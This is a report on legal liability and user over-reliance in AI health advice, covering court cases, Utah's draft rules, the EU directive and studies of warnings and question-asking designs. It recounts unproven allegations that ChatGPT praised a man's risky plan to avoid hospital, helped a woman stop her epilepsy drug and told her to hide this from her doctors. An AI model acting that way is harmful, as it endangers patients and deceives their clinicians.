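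A doctor who signs forty prescriptions is an obvious person to hold responsible because her signature makes her look in control, even if the hospital chose the software and set her workload.

But the nearest human is sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, according to prosecutors, was streaming a television programme. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and stopped putting a second person in its test cars, but it faced no criminal charge. The driver deserved some of the blame, but she also acted as a crumple zone for the company, which took very little of it.

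A fair test of responsibility is whether the person had the information, time and authority to stop the error. If a doctor had all three and didn't check the AI's output, excusing her because an AI was involved would give her less reason to check next time. If she lacked any of them, more of the blame belongs to whoever designed her job.

### Information and disclaimers

American law is lenient towards people who publish wrong information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court ruled that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass.

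The European Union's highest court reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* that wrong health advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product.

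A chatbot that explains what haemoglobin does resembles an encyclopedia. One that takes a user's symptoms and tells her to stay at home seems closer to a navigation chart, because she uses it to decide what to do. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects websites from liability for what other people post, which covers a search engine that links to a bad page about headaches. Many lawyers doubt that this protection extends to a chatbot, since it writes its own sentences.

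The most relevant American ruling so far, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a companion chatbot rather than a health product. A mother sued the chatbot's maker over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed the product liability claims where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that Character.AI and Google settled with five families in January 2026, so the ruling may never be appealed.

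Companies also rely on disclaimers, which help to establish what a product is for, and so how regulators classify it. Disclaimers can also serve as warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned the journalist about errors and a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact.

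That reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a medical injury. Defamation depends on what a reader would believe, whereas a product liability claim asks whether the product was reasonably safe. A general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes may also be too vague to count as an adequate warning about, say, stopping an epilepsy drug. (Whether users change their behaviour because of such warnings is a separate matter.)

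A disclaimer is weakest when used as a waiver, an agreement not to sue. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient gave up his right to sue for negligence, because someone who needs medical care is in no position to bargain. A chatbot company could argue that it isn't a hospital and only supplies information. Its terms of use would therefore protect it best if its product actually did only that.

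### Advice to a clinician

A patient who sues a clinician for malpractice has to show that the clinician owed her care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and harmed her as a result. An AI's advice doesn't replace that standard. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this means for a doctor who receives a recommendation. These are the cases in which the patient comes to harm:

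| AI recommends | Was the AI right? | Doctor's response | Is the doctor probably liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual care | Yes | Rejects it | Yes |
| Usual care | No | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual care | No | Follows it | Yes |

The doctor's liability depends on whether she gave the usual care, however accurate the AI is. She is therefore legally safest using AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, which means losing its help in the cases where it could add most. This will change if consulting an AI becomes part of usual care, because she could then be liable for not using one.

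Jurors may not judge doctors only by whether they gave the usual care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories about a doctor whose choice of drug dose harmed a patient. When the AI recommended the usual dose, participants judged doctors who followed the advice less liable than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the usual dose did not similarly reduce the doctor's perceived liability.

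Ignoring a correct AI warning seems especially risky for doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University, in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% sided with the patient. But when the researchers added that half of the AI's flags are false alarms, the figure fell to 48.8%.

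Without that information, jurors may treat any ignored warning as negligence. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for bleeds and 50 are false alarms. A radiologist correctly dismisses 48 of the false alarms but also dismisses two real bleeds. Only the two patients with missed bleeds have reason to sue, so each jury hears about one ignored warning and nothing about the 48 correct dismissals. A radiologist who expects this could protect herself by ordering more tests after every flag, so the threat of a lawsuit would encourage over-reliance on the AI.

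In a second experiment by the same group, about 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and 53% sided against one who had also read it beforehand. An independent first reading seems to help a doctor in court, even though dermatologists and medical students who committed to an answer first still abandoned many correct answers. In both experiments, each juror read a short summary alone, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses for days and then deliberates together. The percentages are therefore a better guide to the direction of these effects than to how many cases doctors would lose.

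The American Medical Association (AMA) wants the law to move some of this risk away from doctors. In November 2026 it called for legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA thinks that organisation should be responsible for the errors. An earlier AMA framework divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticised vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer pay a vendor's legal losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

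The AMA's best example is an AI that uses incomplete laboratory results to make a plausible recommendation the doctor can't verify. The doctor couldn't have prevented that error, but the vendor or the hospital might have. The case for shielding doctors from liability is much weaker when a competent doctor would have noticed the mistake, because a doctor's review protects patients only if she has a reason to do it properly.

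A legal shield for doctors could also leave injured patients with nobody to hold liable. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If the law also shielded doctors who followed the software, an injured patient could lose against both the developer and the doctor, even if several people had plainly acted badly.

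### Systems that act alone

When an AI acts without a clinician's review, a patient who is harmed may have no doctor to sue for malpractice. She can still sue the developer under product liability law, usually by arguing that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. Under the American learned intermediary doctrine, makers of drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor instead. That rule makes little sense when patients use a product without a doctor.

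An error doesn't prove that the design was defective. If a system decides wrongly in 2% of cases, a patient in that 2% usually has to show that a reasonable change would have prevented the harm, or that the product was less safe than ordinary users expect. The woman with failing kidneys would have a good argument, because an AI that read her latest kidney test could have caught the problem. The same claim would be much harder for a patient with a very rare reaction that no known design would have predicted.

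The organisation that runs the system has duties too. It chooses the product and which patients it is used for, connects it to their records, and watches for a rise in errors. If hospital admissions doubled after a software update and nobody investigated, the organisation could be negligent even if the original design was sound.

Contracts can settle some of this beforehand. The maker of LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye test, carries malpractice insurance for it. Utah's Doctronic pilot also has contractual malpractice cover for the AI's decisions, though JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* cautions that the liability rules for such systems aren't fully settled. Insurance makes the patient more likely to get paid, but it doesn't determine what standard a court should hold the AI to.

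Licensing an AI might make it responsible for the outcome. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes bills for state legislators to copy, would recognise some AI services as a type of healthcare provider. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published an argument that licensing would need common standards and a central authority, and that passing a medical exam is no longer a meaningful test. A licensed AI would still have no money of its own, so the law would also have to specify which company pays.

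The table sets out roughly how American law divides responsibility at present.

| Role | Patient | Clinician | Hospital or operator | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Usually bears the loss if she misapplies a true fact | Must weigh the facts competently | Answers for what it tells patients | Well protected if treated as a publisher; unclear for text that an AI generates |
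| Advice to a clinician | Rarely at fault unless she withheld facts | Must meet the malpractice standard, whether she follows or rejects the AI | Answers for the choice of tool and working conditions | May answer for defects, but licences often leave the decision to the clinician |
| Advice to a patient | May share the fault | None involved | Usually none involved | Disputed in current lawsuits |
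| Substitute | Rarely at fault if she answered honestly | Answers only for supervision | Answers for selection, set-up and monitoring | Product liability, and possibly a provider's duties |

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several American families have sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. No court has tested their allegations, and none has ruled on whether the company is liable in the three suits below.

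Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), written by his lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT-4o's role changed over about a year. In 2024 he asked it mostly general questions about his bowel and prostate conditions, and at least one answer reminded him to consult a healthcare provider. By early 2025 it was interpreting his test results, recommending supplement doses and giving such reminders less often. His lawyers describe it as "fully stepping into the role of a medical practitioner". In this report's terms, they allege that it moved from information to advice and then to substituting for a doctor.

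Winters began having dizzy spells in June 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner for weeks. When he mentioned that people at church thought he should go to hospital, it praised his "physiologically sound path to recovery". Hours before he collapsed on 13 July, it allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. Doctors found large blood clots in both lungs and thought immobility had caused them.

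OpenAI responded that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Product liability law considers the uses a company could reasonably foresee as well as those it intends, and OpenAI reports that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health each week.

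OpenAI has a better defence in the argument that Winters made his own choice. He had seen at least one reminder to consult a professional, his wife is a nurse, and people around him urged him to get help. His lawyers can answer that the chatbot offered him treatment plans unprompted and gave him reasons to discount everyone else's advice. They also say that doctors had dismissed his symptoms for years, so he had less reason to expect doctors to help. A jury that believed both sides could divide the fault between Winters and OpenAI.

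Causation may be harder to prove. His doctors also thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, the advice to rest can't explain all the clots, because at least the first spell came before the weeks in the recliner. ChatGPT's main error would then be keeping him from a diagnosis. But emergency workers who examined him after a spell on 8 June also told him his condition appeared stable.

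Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and the unlicensed practice of medicine. California law presumes negligence when someone breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, and his lawyers want to apply this rule to the medical licensing law. They also cite a newer California law that prohibits AI from implying that a licensed human is providing the care. That law took effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after he fell ill, and the complaint relies mostly on the chatbot's authoritative tone as evidence that ChatGPT implied a licence. Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI is more direct on this point. According to ArentFox Schiff, it alleges that a chatbot on the platform invented a licence number.

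He also wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse to diagnose or treat, end conversations automatically in medical emergencies, and pause ChatGPT Health until it passes independent audits. If his account is right, a refusal would have protected him, but it would also take advice away from people with no doctor. Ending a conversation in an emergency would be dangerous unless the chatbot first told the user to call an ambulance.

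The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT helped her cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero before she died in February. They also allege that the chatbot was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed the schedule for reducing the drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

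They also allege that it advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that she should have checked with a doctor. They must still prove that the missing drug contributed to her death, and people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medicine.

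In an earlier case involving recreational drugs, the family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They alleged that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax with the herbal drug kratom (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026)). OpenAI replied that Nelson had used a version that is no longer available and that clinicians have helped build its current safeguards (Particle.news' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen's Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health*). Better safeguards now may matter to a court deciding whether to pause a product, but they are a weaker answer to a claim for compensation. The family could even use them as evidence that a safer design was possible.

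### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026 Utah's AI office published draft language for the state's 2027 legislative session, which the office describes as "not set in stone". According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft sorts clinical AI by what it can do before a clinician decides. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider approves it. A directive system acts before a provider's review but must follow an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, prescribe or give treatment without meaningful review. The assistive system advises the clinician or only provides information, while the other two substitute for the clinician.

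Meaningful review means that a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches her, and can change or reject it. The draft rules out five things:

- spot checks that cover some outputs and skip the rest
- checks that come once the patient already has the output
- a bare confirmation that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork
- outputs that take effect by default if the clinician does nothing
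- review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output

The last item covers cases where a doctor's signature hides a lack of meaningful review. If the doctor with forty prescriptions has four minutes for all of them and can't judge each one in that time, her software would count as acting without meaningful review. The rule also gives some protection against moral crumple zones, because a hospital couldn't reclassify substitute software as an adviser by adding a hurried doctor. It could still be difficult to prove that a doctor had too little time.

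When a clinician follows mistaken AI advice, the draft presumes that she met the standard of care if nothing the system showed her could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient can overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption doesn't protect the developer or the hospital, and the hospital can still be liable for how it selected, set up or monitored the system. Neither using AI nor declining to use it would in itself count as a breach, and a hospital couldn't require clinicians to use an AI tool as a condition of employment.

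This is close to what the AMA wants, but it puts a doctor at greater risk when she uses a system that shows its sources than when she uses one that shows only an answer. The sources give her more chances to notice an error, and so more ways to lose the presumption. The FDA's conditions for decision support, by contrast, favor showing the basis of a recommendation. Utah could reduce the problem by treating the choice of an opaque system as evidence against the hospital.

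Under the draft, whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review would count as a healthcare provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. Controllers would include the developer and anyone with the authority or practical ability to deploy, configure or disable the system. This may include a hospital that configures the software, so hospitals would have a strong reason to review their contracts. A patient could recover full damages from any one controller, so she wouldn't have to work out whether a wrong dose came from the model or from the hospital's settings.

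The draft would allow directive and autonomous systems to operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. It would also require providers to tell patients when they use certain AI systems (Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*).

### The European directive

The European Union has taken a different route, through product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Psychological harm counts if doctors recognise it as a medical condition.

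A patient could find it almost impossible to prove a defect in an LLM, so the directive makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents once the claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

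Terms of use can't exclude this liability. A court may still reduce the compensation if the patient's own fault contributed to the harm, so the argument that the patient chose to rely on the AI can lower an award.

The directive covers software but not information itself, so it excludes a health e-book and would exclude the horseradish newspaper column. A chatbot's answer is harder to classify. OpenAI could argue that "rest at home" is information, like a sentence in a newspaper. A patient could reply that the software was defective because it did not prompt her to say how her headache began. The Florida judge in *Garcia* made a similar distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses. Complaints about missing questions or disappearing warnings are therefore likely to do better than complaints about a single wrong sentence.

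The directive doesn't help people harmed by older products, unless a company has substantially modified them since. It also doesn't cover a doctor's own mistakes, which still fall under each country's law. Patients who can't show a defect may still sue for negligence under national law, but in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI.

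## Ways to make reliance match reliability

A remedy for over-reliance works only if people reject more of an AI's wrong answers and keep following its right ones. Getting them to reject more answers of both kinds is easier but often harmful. The woman in the earlier example disagreed with an AI in 500 cases, and the AI was right in 400 of them. If a warning made her reject its answer in one more of every ten disagreements, regardless of who was right, she would reject 10 more wrong answers and 40 more right ones.

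### General warnings

The most common remedy is a disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes or isn't a doctor. Companies often display the warning about mistakes permanently under the chat window. The statement that the AI isn't a doctor appears, if at all, in the answer itself, and has become less common.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave 500 common health questions to LLMs from different years. The share of answers with a disclaimer that the model wasn't a qualified professional fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is a weak baseline, but the later decline covers models from several companies. Over the whole period, these disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment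 but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety, where they might seem most useful.

Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted both in 35,055 answers from 41 models, many of them released in 2026. Their questions were all about mental health, and they wrote each case in three voices: a clinician's, a relative's and the patient's own. When a patient or relative asked, 14% of answers included a disclaimer and 95% recommended a professional. Models varied enormously, since 21 of them gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers and one, Qwen 3.5 Plus, in 91%. (An LLM did the counting. In a sample that people also checked, it found advice to see a professional in 85% of answers and they found it in 74%.)

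Most newer models have dropped the disclaimer "I'm not a doctor" but kept the advice to "see a professional", at least for mental health. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, often include neither. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found no such caution in 89.4% of the Overviews on baby care and pregnancy.

Like the program that always answers "ambulance", advice that appears in 95% of answers can't help a user tell which problems need a doctor.

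Caution can also deprive patients of information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked only what the models would recommend, the drug came up in 92% of answers to clinicians but 18% of answers to patients with the same symptoms. The figure for patients rose to 79% when they asked specifically about medication, but someone who doesn't know that a drug exists may not think to ask.

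### Explaining the risks

A fuller warning could explain what goes wrong and why. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on 500 American adults. One group of 116 saw only the usual line under the chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each with one risk of LLMs, an example from a health conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the answer. Some read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. About half of the 384 also read how LLMs work and why that leads to such errors.

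Everyone then looked at the same five scripted conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they used five-point scales to rate their trust in LLMs for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use one.

| | Usual warning | Risk cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in LLMs for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use one | 3.97 | 3.85 |

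Trust clearly dropped, and it dropped more with the health-specific cards. The small difference in confidence could easily be due to chance. Explaining how LLMs work had no clear effect on trust or confidence.

The cards made people less inclined to prefer an LLM to a web search for medical questions and for help in living with a condition, but made little difference for companionship or lifestyle advice, so they didn't produce blanket distrust. However, the cards included no guidance on which health tasks suit an LLM. Nobody had to act on an answer either, so Zhou and colleagues can't tell whether people would have rejected more wrong advice or just more advice, correct or not.

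Among people who saw only the usual warning, those who knew least about LLMs trusted them most and felt most confident about when to use them. The cards narrowed both gaps, but confidence rose only among people who already understood LLMs well. Many participants wrote that they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

They probably lacked an instruction. A man on a blood thinner might get more from "ask here what the drug does, but ask your dentist whether to stop it" than from a page about unreliable AI. Zhou and colleagues suggest linking each risk to a concrete action like this, though they haven't tested it. To write such instructions, the company would have to find out which questions its model handles badly, and check again whenever the model changes. Users would also have to read them, and the experiment took participants 24 minutes on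 average, far longer than most people will spend on warnings before asking about a rash.

### Showing uncertainty

A more useful warning would appear only when the answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of providing one. The first showed a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, the second showed a score for each step of the reasoning, and the third shaded each word according to how low a probability the model had assigned it. The study had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers without any uncertainty markings.

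The shading backfired by making people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't change how often people agreed with it, but made them less sure of their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also did less checking elsewhere, apparently because they used the scores instead. No display reliably improved accuracy.

Part of the problem is that the scores were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used them as current methods produce them, and those methods are often overconfident about wrong answers. Word probabilities also measure how likely a word is to come next, not whether it is true. A model may give "pill" and "tablet" similar probabilities but give a wrong dose a very high one, so the harmless word is shaded and the dangerous one looks safe.

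Expressing uncertainty in plain words may work better. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal mention of uncertainty did. Another promising design is the traffic light based on ratings from three LLMs, which helped physicians spot planted errors. It requires extra computing for every question and will fail when all three models make the same mistake.

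### Links to sources

Links help users check an answer only if they open them. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, showed 57 people a prepared chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. One of the chatbot's three answers contained an error, and each answer came with two links to accurate pages. Although participants earned a small bonus for every question they then got right, 38 of the 57 opened no links.

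People looked at the source pages more often with a friendlier chatbot than with a scientific-sounding one, but they didn't answer more questions correctly. Some participants said the links made them trust the chatbot more even though they hadn't opened them, so unopened links can add to over-reliance.

One approach is to show people the evidence alongside the AI's answer. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the documents behind each verdict available in the same window. They named the documents as their most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong. However, the claims came from fact-checking websites rather than a clinic, and people who find evidence useful may still misjudge it. Reading the evidence also takes time. In early trial sessions, people read the documents so closely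 that they neglected the AI's verdict, and the researchers set a five-minute limit for each claim.

The evidence also has to be good. The dermatology physicians who tested CORA judged that only 61% of its cited passages supported its answers. In tests without physicians, Chanda and colleagues found that CORA could gather enough evidence for only 2,207 of 4,855 questions. A product that answered only when it had adequate sources would be safer, but it would leave more than half of questions like these unanswered.

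### Answering before the AI does

People can also commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do for one-off decisions. But in a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three forcing methods failed, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

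The dermatology physicians all answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

The method could even harm patients. People often stick to their first guess, and if a patient types hers into the chat, the model may simply agree with it. She might do better to decide beforehand, without telling the chatbot, which symptoms would make her seek help whatever it answers.

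*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. If the doctor with forty repeat prescriptions took thirty seconds to write down each dose first, she would spend another twenty minutes on them. Her hospital could require this step only for the riskiest drugs, such as blood thinners, and accept less protection for the rest.

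### Asking questions first

All these remedies still leave the user to judge an answer that may be based on incomplete information. A doctor avoids much of this problem by asking questions. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, doctors made a diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history, before any examination or test, and it agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google built a chatbot that asks users more questions and tested it with people who had health questions of their own. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before it answered. In the next study, the questions came with long answers, and only one of ten participants replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.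 The team then moved the answer into a separate column so that the questions stood alone in the conversation.

In the final study, 130 people used both this chatbot and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. 90% of the ordinary model's first replies contained no questions, compared with 4% of the new chatbot's. People found the new chatbot more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the new chatbot and 3.3 with the ordinary model. Sayres and colleagues had told participants not to act on the answers, so the study measures satisfaction and not whether anyone made a better decision.

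A cheaper approach is to tell an existing model to work more like a clinician. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, published in August, wrote a short instruction with four steps:

1. Before giving advice, ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the problem is.
2. If the person plans something risky, such as drinking alcohol or sleeping it off, tell them plainly whether it is safe.
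3. Recommend a level of care that fits the danger and the uncertainty, without sending everyone to the emergency department.
4. Give anyone who needs care a short summary to read to a clinician.

Researchers tested three models on four scripted patients whose first messages sounded harmless or vague. "Leg sore maybe pulled it", for example, came from a woman on the contraceptive pill with one swollen calf after a long journey, a combination that suggests a blood clot.

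| | Without the instruction | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected a risky plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Provided a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The models corrected most risky plans without help. The one failure came when a 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep". The model's reply treated "drink" as drinking water and encouraged small sips.

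The instruction did less to improve which questions the models asked. In one case, a man with diabetes who had skipped his insulin thought he had food poisoning. When the simulated patient revealed only what the models asked for, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. A model can therefore ask more questions and still miss the most important one. Hua and colleagues ran each combination only once and included no patients who were well, so they can't show whether the instruction also causes unnecessary trips to hospital.

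### The headache answer, before and after

None of the four scripts was about a headache, but the same steps apply to the student who types that her head is killing her and she has an exam tomorrow. An ordinary chatbot might reply like this (both answers here are invented):

> That sounds miserable, especially before an exam. Stress and long hours at a screen often cause headaches. Drinking some water, taking your usual painkiller and lying down in a dark room can help. A headache needs a doctor's attention if it is sudden or severe, if you also have a fever or a stiff neck, or if it lasts more than a few days. Good luck tomorrow!

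The crucial word, "sudden", appears only after a comforting explanation and a plan for the night. The advice attached to it is also too weak, since she needs an ambulance.

With the changes, the first reply contains no advice. It asks how quickly the pain reached its worst, whether she has ever had one like it, and how old she is. She answers that it took seconds, that it is the worst of her life, and that she is 20 and going to bed. The chatbot then replies:

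> Call an ambulance now. A severe headache that starts within seconds can mean bleeding around the brain, and neither of us can rule that out from here. Don't go to bed and wait. Wake your flatmate and unlock the door. You still need to go to hospital even if the pain eases. If you become drowsy, confused or weak before help arrives, call again.
>
> Read this to the operator: "I'm 20. At half past ten I got the worst headache of my life, at full strength within seconds. It hasn't eased. I haven't checked for a fever or a stiff neck."

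The summary lists symptoms but leaves out the suspected diagnosis, so that the doctor can judge the case afresh. It also separates symptoms the patient hasn't checked for from symptoms she doesn't have.

The right advice for her flatmate, whose dull headache is already fading, is to stay at home, and the most important part of that advice is when to seek help. He should call an ambulance if the pain suddenly becomes severe or he gets confused, and contact a doctor if he still has the headache in two days. Doctors call this safety-netting. Hua and colleagues didn't test it separately, and it works only if he remembers the instructions. An app could message him the next day to ask how he is, but it would then have to keep a record of his symptoms.

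When a chatbot asks questions before giving advice, some people will leave before they get any, as many did in Symptomate's chat. So it should start with the question most likely to reveal an emergency, and stop asking as soon as an answer is alarming enough.

### What makers could have to do

Users can't tell which of these designs works, so the companies are responsible for finding out. Their first duty would be to test a product with real people before release. Testing with simulated patients is cheaper, but in the Oxford trial it poorly predicted the results with real people.

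Such tests needn't cost much. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new design raises the share of people who choose the right level of care from 43%, as in the Oxford study, to 50%. It would need about 800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Paying them $6 each, as Zhou and colleagues paid their participants, would cost less than $10,000. Recruitment, doctors' time to write the cases and a few weeks' delay would add to this, but the total would still be small for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

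A test of AI health advice has to measure what people decide to do, because they can enjoy a conversation that misleads them. It needs scripted emergencies, since volunteers rarely have something as urgent as a haemorrhage when they take part. It also needs people's own questions, because people acting out a script aren't frightened or in pain.

A good test result also goes out of date. Flathers and colleagues could tie only five of their 41 models to a dated version, and developers can update some of the others without notice. The second duty would therefore be to repeat the tests after each update and to follow what happens to users. In Utah's pilots, physicians review some of the AI's decisions, but nobody does this for a public chatbot. With users' permission, a company could find out how many of the people its chatbot advised to stay at home were in hospital a week later. Those users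 would give up some privacy, and people who agree may differ from those who don't.

The third duty would be to tell patients when an AI is advising them or deciding for them, whether a clinician has reviewed the result, and how often the system is wrong on problems like theirs. Utah's draft law would require the first disclosure for certain systems. Disclosure may also lead some patients to ignore a correct warning, because people rate advice as somewhat less credible when they think it comes from an AI. But a patient who wrongly assumes that a doctor has reviewed her case has no reason to ask for a doctor's review.
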